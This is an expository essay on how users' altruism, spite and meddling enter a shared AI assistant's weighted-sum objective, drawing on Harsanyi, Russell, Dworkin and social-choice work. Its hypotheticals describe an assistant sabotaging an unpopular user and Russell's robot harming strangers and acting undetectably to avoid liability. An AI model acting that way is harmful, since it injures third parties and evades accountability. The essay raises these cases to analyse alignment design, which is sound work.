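# Preferences about other people in a shared AI assistant's objective: altruism, spite and meddling

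## An assistant that maximises a weighted sum of its users' utilities

An AI assistant that works for several people at once has to trade one person's wishes against another's. One proposal, which comes from utilitarian philosophy and welfare economics, is to give the assistant a single objective, a weighted sum of its users' utilities. A person's utility is a number for each outcome, higher for the outcomes that the person prefers. The assistant maximises

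a_1 U_1 + ... + a_n U_n,

where U_i is user i's utility and a_i is the weight on it. The complication is that people have preferences about one another. They want their friends to do well and their rivals to do badly, and they hold opinions on how a housemate ought to live. All of this can be part of a person's utility, and whatever is part of a person's utility goes into the sum.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol share a house and an assistant, which has 100 hours of help to divide among them. Each person's well-being, meaning how well their own life goes, is the natural logarithm of the hours they receive, so early hours matter much more than late ones. Going from 10 hours to 20, for example, adds as much well-being as going from 40 to 80. Bob cares only about his own well-being. Alice is fond of Bob, and her utility is her own well-being plus 0.5 times his. Carol resents Bob, and her utility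 is her own well-being minus 0.8 times his. The numbers 0.5 and −0.8 are *caring factors*, and all the others in the house are zero.

Without the affection and the resentment, the problem would be easy. Equal weights would give each person 33⅓ hours, and unequal weights would divide the hours in proportion to the weights. Affection and resentment make people prefer some outcomes that give them fewer hours. Alice would rather have 30 hours while Bob has 40 than have 40 hours while Bob has 20. Carol would give up ten of her 40 hours just so that Bob has 20 hours instead of 40.

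### Assistance games, with one user and with several

AI safety researchers use the term *assistance game*, originally *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game*, for a formal model of a machine that tries to help a person without knowing in advance what the person wants. The person and the machine are the two players, and both receive the person's payoff, which only the person knows. The machine starts with a range of guesses about that payoff, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it watches what the person does. Rohin Shah, who summarised this work for his Alignment Newsletter, points out that the person can then do better than act as if the machine were absent, because some actions are worth taking for what they teach the machine. The machine has a reason to ask questions while it is unsure, and to let the person switch it off.

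When an assistant has several users, they no longer all share one payoff. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for N people whose payoffs may differ widely. In the version it analyses, the people first choose among a set of options to show what they like, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Unlike the user in a one-user game, someone who knows the robot is watching may be tempted to choose misleadingly so that the robot's actions favour them more. But that person has to live with a worse option in the meantime, and the paper explores how far this deters misleading choices.

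A companion paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) reports a more definite result. If people obtain a large enough fraction of the total reward through their own work, a condition the paper calls collegiality, their work reveals their preferences straightforwardly. This avoids the problem posed by Gibbard's theorem (roughly, that any non-dictatorial procedure for choosing among three or more outcomes leaves room for strategic behaviour). In the household, Carol could exaggerate her love of clean windows, but if she had to do much of the cleaning herself, she would have to spend her afternoons on it.

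Honesty makes the numbers in the sum accurate, but it doesn't separate spiteful preferences from the rest. If Carol truthfully reveals that she would give up ten hours to see Bob do worse, a robot that maximises the sum of payoffs will treat this as information about her payoff and act on it.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. Economists had by then largely stopped treating welfare as a sum of satisfactions. Harsanyi opens the paper by recalling Abram Bergson's recommendation to replace the sum with a function of any form, which each person would choose according to their own value judgements. Harsanyi showed, however, that a few modest conditions imply that the function must be a sum.

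The conditions concern preferences over *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An example is a 50% chance that the assistant spends Saturday on Alice's garden and a 50% chance that it spends the day on Bob's tax return. Putting the assistant in the place of Harsanyi's moral judge gives three premises.

1. Each user's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The user can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons never run in a circle. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves a preference as it was. And no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it could not be outweighed.
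2. The assistant's own ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
3. The assistant's ranking obeys the *Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers x to y, then x ranks above y. The theorem uses a slightly stronger form. If every user is indifferent between x and y, so is the assistant, and if at least one user prefers x while nobody prefers y, the assistant ranks x higher.

The first two premises make it possible to give every outcome a number, for each user and for the assistant, so that the better lottery is always the one with the higher expected number. The conclusion, in the form that Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give it, is that for any such utility functions U_1, ..., U_n of the users and W of the assistant there are positive constants a_1, ..., a_n and a constant b with

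W = a_1 U_1 + ... + a_n U_n + b.

The constant b doesn't affect any comparison between options, so the assistant in effect maximises a weighted sum of its users' utilities. If a designer wants an assistant to treat risk coherently and respect unanimity, its objective must take this form.

Harsanyi's original version of the theorem used only the indifference half of the Pareto principle. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) note in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that the weights in that version need not be positive, so an assistant could satisfy it while working against one of its users. Even with the full principle, the premises do not determine the sizes of the weights. Equal weights need a further axiom of symmetry, which Harsanyi added later. The theorem also requires the users to agree about probabilities. If they disagree, the weight on each person's utility has to shift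 over time towards those whose expectations turn out to be right, as Stuart Russell (2019) describes in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

A weight has meaning only once the scales of the different utilities are fixed. If we double all of Carol's utilities and halve her weight, the assistant behaves exactly as before. Equal weights therefore make sense only if we can compare a unit of Carol's utility with a unit of Bob's, and the economists William Stanley Jevons and Kenneth Arrow both denied that anyone can. Harsanyi replied that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when they decide which family member most needs the last of the food. He argued that two people who behave alike, after allowing for differences in taste and upbringing, probably feel alike too. Russell is also fairly optimistic, and suspects that people's scales differ,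 but typically not by very large factors. From here on, we assume that the comparison is possible. This assumption is built into the household example, where an hour benefits Alice, Bob and Carol equally if they start with the same number of hours.

### What the utilities contain

The theorem's premises require Carol's preferences to be consistent but don't restrict what they are about. Her preferences can be spiteful or meddlesome. For example, a utility function that includes −0.8 times Bob's well-being satisfies all the axioms. The U_C in the theorem represents everything Carol prefers, including what she wants for Bob.

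Harsanyi knew this. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, an essay of 1977 that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he wrote that most people's personal preferences are not completely selfish, since people give extra weight to the interests of family and friends as well as to their own. ("Personal" there means whatever guides a person's everyday conduct, as against the impartial judgements that he called moral preferences. The word has a narrower meaning below.)

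Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, following the philosopher John Broome, read the theorem differently, replacing "Alice prefers x to y" with "x is better for Alice than y". The utilities then measure what is good for each person, and Carol's resentment counts only if Bob's misfortune makes her own life go better. The mathematics is the same on either reading, so it gives no reason to choose between them. Amartya Sen raised the related objection that utilities derived from choices under risk may not measure well-being at all. Mongin and Pivato accept the logical point but add that it shows only that the axioms do not guarantee a link between these utilities and well-being, which further assumptions might supply.

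The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of preference. A *personal preference* is about what one gets or does oneself, as when Bob wants the assistant to cook his dinner on Thursdays. An *external preference* is about what other people get or do, as when Alice wants Bob to have more help with his tax return. Dworkin objected to counting external preferences, arguing that some people would then count more than once.

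An *antisocial preference* is an external preference that another person be worse off, from malice, sadism, envy, resentment or pride. Carol wants Bob's laundry left undone, and would want this even if nobody else got the time. If she were only greedy, wanting more hours for herself and not caring whose they were, her preference would be personal, even though Bob might well lose out.

A *meddlesome* or nosy preference is about how another person decides a matter private to that person. Suppose Alice wants Bob to spend his hours of help on job applications rather than his model railway. She may want this purely out of affection, so a meddlesome preference need not involve ill will. A caring factor cannot represent her wish, because it attaches to how well Bob's life goes overall, not to what he does with it. Sen and Williams give the case of a man who does not want to read a certain book but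 wants even more strongly that a particular woman not read it. They doubt that the strength of his desire settles how much it matters. They argue that one can believe nothing matters unless somebody wants it, yet deny that it matters in proportion to how much somebody wants it. This leaves room to give personal preferences more weight than external ones.

Harsanyi's principle of *preference autonomy* is that, in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." To correct for mistakes, he held that only a person's true preferences should count, meaning those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and had a clear head. This excludes some resentment. If Carol is angry because she wrongly believes that Bob broke her bicycle, her true preferences may contain no grudge, and an assistant that ignores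 the grudge is still deferring to her.

But perhaps he did break it, and Carol still resents him after the calmest reflection. Harsanyi argues in his 1977 essay that sadism, envy, resentment and malice must stay out of the sum even when they are among a person's true preferences, because goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help hurt another. This exclusion is compatible with autonomy, because autonomy concerns what is good for Carol and exclusion concerns what other people owe her. Still, somebody other than Carol now decides which of her wants count in the sum. Russell accepts this too. He insists that AI researchers should not decide what people's preferences ought to be, but a few pages later he endorses Harsanyi's exclusion as a reasonable place for designers to intervene cautiously.

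Excluding some preferences also weakens the link to the theorem, because the assistant may then not satisfy the Pareto principle as applied to the preferences people actually hold. One can apply the theorem to the remaining preferences and get a weighted sum again, but the same is true of any other selection of consistent preferences.

### One loyal assistant each

If each person had a separate assistant that ignored everyone else, nobody would have to add up utilities, but no assistant would weigh a spiteful user's preferences against other people's. In the household, an assistant that served only Alice and had sole control of the 100 hours would give her 66⅔, Bob 33⅓ and Carol none. Bob's would give all 100 to Bob. Carol's would be the most worrying, because her utility rises without limit as Bob's hours approach zero, so her assistant would always have a reason to take more from him. A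 shared assistant with equal weights would at least count Bob's own utility and Alice's affection for him against Carol's resentment.

Russell makes the argument with an owner named Harriet and her loyal robot, Robbie. Harriet has forgotten that her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general, so Robbie delays the secretary-general's plane. If Harriet were scrupulous, she would never want this, so Robbie would not do it. If she were indifferent to other people, Robbie would have no reason to avoid doing this or stealing from their bank accounts. A sadistic Harriet would be far worse, because Robbie would look for ways to hurt people for her enjoyment.

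Rules help less than one might hope. Making Harriet liable for whatever Robbie does gives Robbie a reason to avoid getting caught, which a capable machine can do by acting undetectably. Much of the harm would also be legal. Robbie could cut in line at the supermarket whenever possible, or walk past a man having a heart attack so that the ice cream does not melt, and legislators would have to keep passing new laws to close the loopholes. Shah argues that people who care less about others would gain, because their assistants could use plans that a kinder person's assistant would rule out. He is less sure than Russell that this would end badly. Once everyone has a powerful assistant, the ordinary social penalties for bad behaviour might grow along with the opportunities for it, and the result would depend on whether AI does more to help people break norms or to help others catch those who do.

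Russell concludes that an assistant loyal to its owner is hard to make work unless it also considers other people's preferences. But he does not want it to weigh everyone on Earth equally. In his example of a robot that does, Harriet comes home hungry after a long day, and Robbie, her robot, announces that it is leaving for Somalia, where people need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Robbie must keep some loyalty to Harriet, and Russell suggests that the amount might depend on what she paid.

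## How caring and hostility change the weights

The weights a_1, ..., a_n say how loyal a shared assistant is to each user, but they don't settle how much help each user gets, because the users' feelings about one another matter too. Russell models this with two people. He splits each person's preferences into those about their own *intrinsic well-being*, written w, which covers things like shelter, warmth and safety, and those about the other person's well-being:

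U_A = w_A + C_AB w_B

U_B = w_B + C_BA w_A

Here C_AB is Alice's caring factor towards Bob, like the 0.5 and −0.8 in the household, and C_BA is his towards her.

Russell admits that people dispute whether preferences split so neatly into two kinds. The straight-line form is also a simplification. Some people mind severe inequality, so their concern for Bob's well-being grows as it falls further behind everyone else's. A fixed caring factor cannot express this, but Russell points out that more general models can.

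### Effective weights

To see what the assistant does, we put these utilities into its objective and collect the terms. For two users,

a_A U_A + a_B U_B = (a_A + a_B C_BA) w_A + (a_B + a_A C_AB) w_B.

The same thing happens with any number of users. Person j's well-being appears in their own utility, where the assistant multiplies it by a_j. It also appears in the utility of every other person i who has feelings about j, where the assistant multiplies it by a_i C_ij. Adding these up gives person j's *effective weight*:

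e_j = a_j + Σ a_i C_ij, where the sum runs over every other user i.

So the assistant behaves exactly as if its users had no feelings about each other but had the weights e_1, ..., e_n. Popularity raises a user's effective weight and unpopularity lowers it, which is what Dworkin objected to. Users' feelings affect other people's effective weights but not their own.

In the household, let a_A = a_B = a_C = 1. Nobody has feelings about Alice or Carol, so their effective weights stay at 1. Bob's weight is 1 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. Since well-being is the logarithm of hours, an extra hour for someone who already has h hours adds about 1/h to their well-being and e/h to the objective. The assistant moves hours between people until e/h is the same for everyone, so it divides the 100 hours in proportion to the effective weights.

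| Feelings in the sum | Effective weights (Alice, Bob, Carol) | Alice's hours | Bob's hours | Carol's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Alice's affection only | 1, 1.5, 1 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 28.6 |
| Carol's resentment only | 1, 0.2, 1 | 45.5 | 9.1 | 45.5 |
| Both | 1, 0.7, 1 | 37.0 | 25.9 | 37.0 |

Alice and Carol gain the same number of hours from Carol's resentment, though only Carol wanted Bob to lose any. Alice would slightly prefer an even split, because she cares more about Bob's loss than about her 3.7 extra hours. Of the three, only Carol prefers the final division to an even one.

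Russell considers a selfish Alice and a kind Bob. The assistant protects Bob from the worst of Alice's greed, but it typically leaves him with less well-being than her, because his kindness adds to the weight on hers. Russell writes that Bob would be at peace with this and would resist any transfer from Alice to himself, since it would lower his overall happiness. In Russell's model, however, Bob would welcome a small transfer. At the division that maximises U_A + U_B, moving a few minutes of help from Alice to Bob barely changes the sum. Alice loses by the transfer because she cares only about herself, so Bob must gain about as much. If Bob's caring factor is 0.5 and there are 100 hours of help to divide, the assistant gives him 40, but he would prefer 66⅔.

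Russell's example of such a Bob is the father of a newborn, Alice. Russell's claim is nearly right in this case, since with a caring factor of 10, Bob gets 8.3 hours and would like 9.1.

### When a weight becomes negative

Suppose six people share an assistant with equal weights, and five of them mildly dislike the sixth. Each of the five has a caring factor of −0.25 towards him, so each would give up a unit of their own well-being only if doing so lowered his by more than four. The sixth person's effective weight is 1 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.25, so the assistant's objective rises when his well-being falls.

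The assistant will therefore harm him, not just neglect him. If his well-being is the logarithm of his hours, the objective rises without limit as his hours approach zero. An assistant that can affect him in other ways has a reason to lose his letters or book his dentist's appointment for the morning of his job interview. This can happen even if none of the five is cruel. With equal weights, the caring factors towards one person only have to add up to less than −1, so the larger the group, the less hostile each member needs to be. In an office of 101 people, an average caring factor of −0.011 from the other 100 towards one colleague is enough.

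Unequal weights can also make a person's effective weight negative. If the household's assistant gives Carol a weight of 2 because she pays for it, her resentment counts double and Bob's effective weight is 1 + 0.5 − 1.6 = −0.1. People outside the group are even more exposed because they have no weight of their own. The effective weight of a neighbour who is not a user depends entirely on how the users feel about them, so one user's grudge makes it negative if the others are indifferent.

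Harsanyi's theorem allows the weight on the sixth person's well-being to be negative. The theorem makes the weights on utilities positive, and his utility still has a weight of 1, but his well-being is also part of five other utilities. As long as all the effective weights are positive, the assistant's choice is at least efficient in the ordinary sense that nobody's own life could go better without somebody else's going worse. Edgeworth similarly found in 1881 that moderate sympathy between two traders narrows the range of efficient bargains but adds no new ones. Once a weight is negative, efficiency is no longer guaranteed, and the assistant may waste hours just to keep one person from getting them.

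### The choice of scale

All these numbers depend on how we compare one person's utility with another's. Russell's equations give each person's own well-being a coefficient of 1, then add terms for their feelings about other people. Alice's utility therefore includes the same well-being term as a selfish person's, plus her concern for Bob. The more people Alice cares about or hates, the more her utility can vary, and the more influence she has on the sum.

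We could instead assume that everybody has the same total stake in what happens and divides it between themselves and others. We would then divide each user's coefficients by the sum of their absolute values. Alice's 1 and 0.5 become 0.67 and 0.33, Carol's 1 and −0.8 become 0.56 and −0.44, and Bob, who cares only about himself, keeps his 1. Bob's effective weight is now 1 + 0.33 − 0.44 = 0.89, while Alice has 0.67 and Carol 0.56. Alice gets 31.6 hours, Bob 42.1 and Carol 26.3.

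Bob's share has gone from the smallest to the largest, although nobody's preferences have changed. Alice and Carol would still make the same trades between their own well-being and Bob's. Rescaling has the same effect as keeping Russell's equations and lowering the weight on Alice's utility to 0.67 and on Carol's to 0.56.

The first division, 37.0, 25.9 and 37.0, follows from assuming that a unit of a person's own well-being adds the same amount to their utility, whoever they are and whatever else they care about. The second follows from assuming that everyone's coefficients have the same total size, so that caring about others leaves less for oneself. We cannot determine which assumption is right from people's choices, because Alice's behaviour shows only that Bob's well-being matters half as much to her as her own. Somebody has to decide whether her affection gives her more at stake than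 Bob has, or the same total divided between her well-being and his.

The second scale also makes it harder for a weight to become negative. In the group of six, each hostile user's coefficients become 0.8 and −0.2, so the sixth person's effective weight is zero, and it would take another hostile user to make it negative. In the household, Carol could not make Bob's weight negative on her own, however much she hated him, but two users who hated him enough could.

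The rescaling method also matters. Suppose we made the coefficients themselves add up to 1, rather than their absolute values. Carol's add up to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so dividing by that sum would turn them into 5 and −4, and her hostility would outweigh everyone else's preferences in the house.

### Caring about another person's whole utility

In Russell's model, Alice cares about how well Bob's own life goes. She might care instead about his utility as a whole, including what he feels about other people. Economists call this *non-paternalistic* altruism, since Alice then wants for Bob whatever Bob wants, rather than what she thinks is good for him. The equations become

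U_A = w_A + C_AB U_B

U_B = w_B + C_BA U_A.

Each utility now depends on the other, and Russell mentions this circularity as a reason for preferring the simpler version. For two people it is easy to solve. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

U_A = (w_A + C_AB w_B) / (1 − C_AB C_BA),

and Bob's utility has the same form with the letters exchanged. The denominator comes from a series of echoes. If Alice gains one unit of well-being, Bob's utility rises by C_BA, which raises Alice's by C_AB C_BA, which raises Bob's again, and so on. When both factors are 0.5, the echoes shrink quickly and add up to a third of the original unit, so Alice's utility is 1.33 w_A + 0.67 w_B.

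When the two factors multiply to 1, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. When they multiply to more than 1, it gives an absurd one. *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* describes a Romeo and Juliet who love spaghetti and each other. Suppose that each cares about the other's utility with a factor of 1.2, and that their intrinsic well-being depends only on spaghetti. The denominator is then 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, and Romeo's utility is about −2.3 times his own well-being minus 2.7 times Juliet's. Juliet's utility follows the same pattern, so the formula implies that both would be happier with less spaghetti, even though they love it.

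For any number of people, we can collect the utilities into a list U, the well-beings into a list w, and the caring factors into a table C, with zeros where a person's factor towards themselves would be. Then U = w + CU, and the solution is

U = (I − C)⁻¹ w,

where I is the identity matrix. A simple condition guarantees that this makes sense: for each person, the absolute values of their caring factors must add up to less than 1. The echoes then die away, and there is exactly one solution. The condition is stricter than necessary, since two people with factors of 2 and 0.1 also have a perfectly good solution, but it is easy to check.

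Theodore Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when a system of interdependent utilities like this determines each person's utility for every allocation of goods. He showed that well-behaved systems can be analysed with the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. In the simplest version of that theory, each diagonal entry of a matrix outweighs the other entries in its row combined. For I − C, this is the condition just given. Bergstrom also worked out which changes to the interdependent utilities leave people's preferences over allocations unchanged. Because different systems can produce the same choices, behaviour alone may not reveal people's caring factors.

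Hajime Hori (2001), in *Non‐paternalistic Altruism and Utility Interdependence*, gave conditions under which non-paternalistic utilities exist and fully described their form. He used these results to extend the second theorem of welfare economics (roughly, that markets can reach any efficient allocation if we first redistribute wealth suitably) to people who care about each other in this way. He also proved that a game of voluntary gift-giving has an equilibrium. These results don't show that the model describes people accurately. Russell accepts that stable solutions can sometimes be found but says that "the underlying model can be questioned", and cites Hori (2009) on the subject.

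The two models give the same result in the household because Bob has no feelings about anyone, so his utility depends only on his own well-being. Using Russell's scale again, suppose that Bob becomes as fond of Alice as she is of him, with a caring factor of 0.5. If people care only about each other's well-being, the effective weights are 1.5 for Alice, 0.7 for Bob and 1 for Carol, and the hours are 46.9, 21.9 and 31.3. If they care about each other's whole utility, the weights are 1.47, 0.93 and 1, and the hours are 43.1, 27.5 and 29.4.

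Alice does worse in the second case because Carol's resentment now reaches her. Carol wants Bob to be dissatisfied, Alice's well-being satisfies him, and so Carol has a reason to want less for Alice, against whom she has no grudge at all. Bob does better because Alice's affection for him now brings his own affection back to him. In this model the effective weights satisfy

e_j = a_j + Σ e_i C_ij,

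which differs from the earlier formula only in having e_i where it had a_i. It helps to be liked, and it helps even more to be liked by somebody whom others like.

### Group decisions on social networks

Computer scientists have applied both models to choices that affect a whole group, such as where to eat or whom to elect. *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari and Boutilier, 2014) represents the group as a network in which each person puts some weight on their own preferences and some on each neighbour's. People care about their neighbours' intrinsic preferences in the paper's *local* model, as in Russell's equations, and about their neighbours' whole utility in its *global* model.

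Each person's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so on this scale, caring more about others leaves less weight for oneself. In the local model, it is as if each person delegated part of their vote to their neighbours. People report only their own preferences and how much they care about each neighbour, and the system works out the combined preferences. They don't have to know what their neighbours want.

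The choice of model can matter a lot, as shown by an example in both the 2014 paper and a longer version, *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson, 2019). Four people choose between options a, b and c. Each person gets two points of utility from their favourite, one from their second choice and none from their last. Persons 1 and 2 like a best, person 3 likes b and person 4 likes c.

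| Model | Effective weights of persons 1 to 4 | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own preferences only | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Local | 0.7, 0.4, 1.5, 1.4 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Global | 0.71, 0.27, 0.65, 2.36 | 2.62 | 4.38 | 5.00 |

(The 2019 paper prints 3.3 for option a in the local model, but its weights give 3.7. Option b wins either way.) Persons 1 and 2 care a lot about person 3, who therefore has the most weight in the local model. But person 3 puts only 0.2 on their own preferences and 0.6 on person 4. In the global model, most of the weight given to person 3 therefore passes to person 4, who keeps most of it, and option c wins.

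The global model needs a safeguard against circularity. If two people each put all their weight on the other, any pair of equal utilities solves the equations, and their own tastes have no effect. Salehi-Abari and Boutilier prove that there is exactly one solution if everyone puts some weight on their own preferences.

Finding it directly means inverting a matrix with a row for every person, which is slow for a city or a large website. Their algorithm, *iterated candidate elimination*, avoids this. It starts by giving everyone the lowest possible utility for every option. In each round, it recalculates each person's utility from their own preferences and their neighbours' latest utilities, much as friends might keep adjusting to each other's reactions. Then it adds up the totals and discards any option that is too far behind the leader to catch up. After t rounds, the gap that counts as too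 far is

2n(d − c)(1 − s)^t,

where n is the number of people, c and d are the lowest and highest possible utilities, and s is the smallest weight that anyone puts on their own preferences. In a three-person example that Salehi-Abari and colleagues work through, s is 0.3 and utilities run from 0 to 1. After five rounds, the trailing option is 1.12 behind and the threshold has fallen to 1.01, so the algorithm stops. In simulations with 1,000 people and five options, it took about 20 rounds on average when people put a quarter of their weight on themselves, and about 100 when they put only a twentieth.

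The same simulations, which used random networks and preferences, measured what happens when a system ignores people's concern for each other. When people cared about each other's whole utility and put a quarter of their weight on themselves, a system that counted only intrinsic preferences chose the wrong option 51% of the time. On average, it lost 22% of the difference in total utility between the best and worst options. A system that used the local model instead of the global one chose wrongly in only 12% of cases, though the approximation became poor in strongly hierarchical networks, where concern runs mostly in one direction.

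Random preferences give the options nearly equal totals, so small changes in weight can easily change the winner. Salehi-Abari and Boutilier therefore repeated the test with 3,800 complete rankings of nine candidates from the Dublin West constituency in Ireland's 2002 general election. Ignoring empathy still changed the winner in 22% to 46% of cases, depending on the model and the voting rule. The average loss was only 1% to 3% of the possible range, though the worst was around 40%. The test used real ballots but simulated the friendships between voters, so these figures do not measure how much real voters care about each other. Salehi-Abari and Boutilier say it is essential to find out how common empathetic preferences are.

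None of this work includes anyone like Carol. Salehi-Abari and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent groups with spiteful or envious members, but argue that it still covers many groups of friends, colleagues and neighbours. *Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (2025) applies the local and global models to panels of experts and also assumes "no jealousy or malice".

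The mathematics also works without this restriction. If each person's weights add up to 1 in absolute value, and everyone gives themselves some weight, the echoes shrink toward zero whether the other weights are positive or negative. But the comparison with voting fails, because a sufficiently unpopular person would have a negative number of votes. The more they wanted to go to a particular restaurant, the less likely the group would be to go there.

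## Is altruism counted twice?

If two users start with equal weights and one of them is widely loved, that user ends up with a higher effective weight and more of the assistant's help. As Chang (2000) recounts in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that utilitarianism owes much of its appeal to equality, because it counts everyone's wishes equally. He thought that counting external preferences undermines this equality, because a person's chances then also depend on how much other people like them or approve of the way they live.

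### Dworkin's argument and Hart's reply

Dworkin imagined a town that must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Many citizens who don't swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences, each swimmer benefits from a stranger's wish that they swim as well as from their own. Dworkin called this a form of double counting. Other citizens want the pool because they think the theatre is immoral. If the town counts their preferences too, actors and audiences lose out because of the opinions of people whose own leisure isn't affected.

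In a later version of the argument, Dworkin imagines a constitution under which Sarah's preferences count twice as much as anyone else's, which is clearly not equal treatment. He then supposes that the constitution is neutral, but many people love Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If their wish is included in the sum, Sarah again gets much more than she otherwise would. Dworkin concludes that the neutral constitution has become as unequal as the openly biased one.

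H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that nobody's preferences count twice. Sarah wants more for herself and each friend wants her to have more, but these are different people's wishes, and each counts once. If we ignore the friends' wishes, we count the friends for less than other people, which is also unequal. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker called this "half counting". Chang agrees that the label "double counting" begs the question, because it fits only if we have already decided on other grounds that the friends' wishes should not count.

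Dworkin answered that Hart's complaint would have some force if the friends were casting votes. Someone who gives their only vote to Sarah has none left for themselves, so discarding it would cheat them of their share of power. But in a utilitarian sum, a person who reports an extra preference for Sarah's success does not weaken any of their other preferences, so they have more influence on the total than somebody who is indifferent to Sarah.

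Whether this is true depends on the choice of scale. Suppose that ten people, including Sarah, share an assistant with 100 hours of help, and that everyone's well-being is again the logarithm of their hours. Three are friends of Sarah's who care about her well-being as much as their own. Sarah and the other six care only about their own.

| | Sarah's hours | Each friend's hours | Each other person's hours |
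|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's affection counts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Affection adds to a person's total stake | 30.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Everyone has the same total stake | 25 | 5 | 10 |

In the second row, which uses Russell's scale, a friend's affection for Sarah is added to a full preference for their own well-being. This is what Dworkin describes, and the six people who have no interest in Sarah each lose 2.3 hours as a result. In the third row, each friend splits a fixed total equally between Sarah and themselves, as they might divide a vote. All of Sarah's gain then comes from her friends, and the other six keep their ten hours.

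On the third row's scale, Baker's phrase is literally correct. If we delete the friends' affection for Sarah and do nothing else, each friend keeps a weight of only 0.5 and gets 5.9 hours, while Sarah and the other six get 11.8 each. A designer who uses this scale and wants to leave affection out therefore also has to restore the friends' own weights to 1. We cannot determine from people's choices which scale is right, so we cannot use those choices to settle the dispute between Dworkin and Hart either.

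Dworkin's argument is about consistency, not arithmetic. He wrote that the phrase "double counting" was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it." Under utilitarianism, nobody is more entitled than anybody else to have their preferences satisfied. A Nazi wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. A utilitarian official must believe that the Nazi's theory of justice is false and that officials should oppose it. Dworkin argues that the official cannot also have a duty to satisfy the Nazi's preference as energetically as any other.

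Dworkin rejected the obvious reply that the official counts only the Nazi's disappointment, not the truth of the Nazi's beliefs. He thought a utilitarian official can be neutral between people who like poetry and people who like a pub game, but not between utilitarianism and Nazism. The one solution he allowed was to give everyone's political views equal weight when choosing a constitution, which might then count only personal preferences. Similarly, housemates could vote out of love or principle on how their assistant should divide its time, and still adopt a rule that leaves out their feelings about each other.

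Few critics accept that there is a strict contradiction. Chang points out that a utilitarian can reject a theory, try to talk people out of it, and still believe in satisfying the preferences of people who still hold it. In *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (*Utilitas*, 1994), O'Connor adds that even if the Nazi's preference won the count, it would win on utilitarian grounds, which would undermine the Nazi's own claim about why the theory is right. O'Connor also worries that Dworkin's reasoning would create so many rights against other people's pursuits that the idea of a right might become trivial.

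Chang describes this utilitarian as partly a political pollster, who makes some people's lives worse to satisfy a theory because it is popular, even though the utilitarian thinks it is false.

The consistency argument applies less well to Sarah's friends. Dworkin says that even preferences from special affection "invade the space" of utilitarianism, but someone who loves Sarah may have no theory about what she deserves. Chang therefore gives a different reason for leaving such preferences out. If the sum is meant to treat everyone's interests impartially, an impartial observer would not give weight to a partial preference. This reason also persuaded Harsanyi. His 1977 essay kept affection for family and friends in the sum, but he later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences, including kind ones, should be left out.

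The exclusion covers a great deal because, as Regan objects in *Glosses on Dworkin* (1978), almost every law in a large and varied democracy responds to external preferences. Minimum-wage laws usually pass because people who earn more than the minimum want a fairer distribution of income, yet Dworkin had defended these laws as unlikely to depend on external preferences. Critics have also doubted that anyone can draw a clear line between personal and external preferences, according to the entry *Preference* in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy. Chang notes that if the "goods" a person wants for themselves include the satisfaction of seeing others do well, every external preference becomes a personal one.

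For a shared assistant, Regan's objection is less serious than it looks. Suppose Bob is ill and Alice wants him to have more help. An assistant that ignores her wish will still give Bob more hours if the extra hours would improve his well-being more than anyone else's. Counting her wish would change the division only by giving him more than his need alone would.

### Sympathy that changes one's own happiness

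The economist Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, also thinks that counting altruism can be multiple counting, but he differs on which altruism to leave out. If Alice is happier when Bob does well and sad when he does badly, Ng calls this *minding*, or affective altruism. If she is willing to help Bob even when doing so makes her less happy overall, including the pleasure of helping him, Ng calls this *concerning*, or non-affective altruism. He would count only minding.

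His example has two people. The man cares only about his own happiness. The woman's utility is her own happiness plus half of his.

| Option | His happiness | Her happiness | Total happiness | His utility | Her utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| z | 8 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 17 |

If z is available, everyone agrees on it. The woman accepts less happiness than she would have under x because the man gains so much. If only x and y are available, total happiness is higher under x and total utility is higher under y. Ng says x is clearly right. If we ignore who gets what, x gives one person 7 and the other 2, while y gives one person 6 and the other 2, so x is better under any impartial rule that treats more happiness as better. Total utility is higher under y only because it counts the man's happiness 1.5 times, once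 in his own utility and another half through the woman's concern for him.

The woman herself prefers x to y, by 8 to 5. She cares about the man, but not enough to give up 5 units of happiness so that he can gain 4. In the sum, her concern becomes a reason for a sacrifice that she does not want to make.

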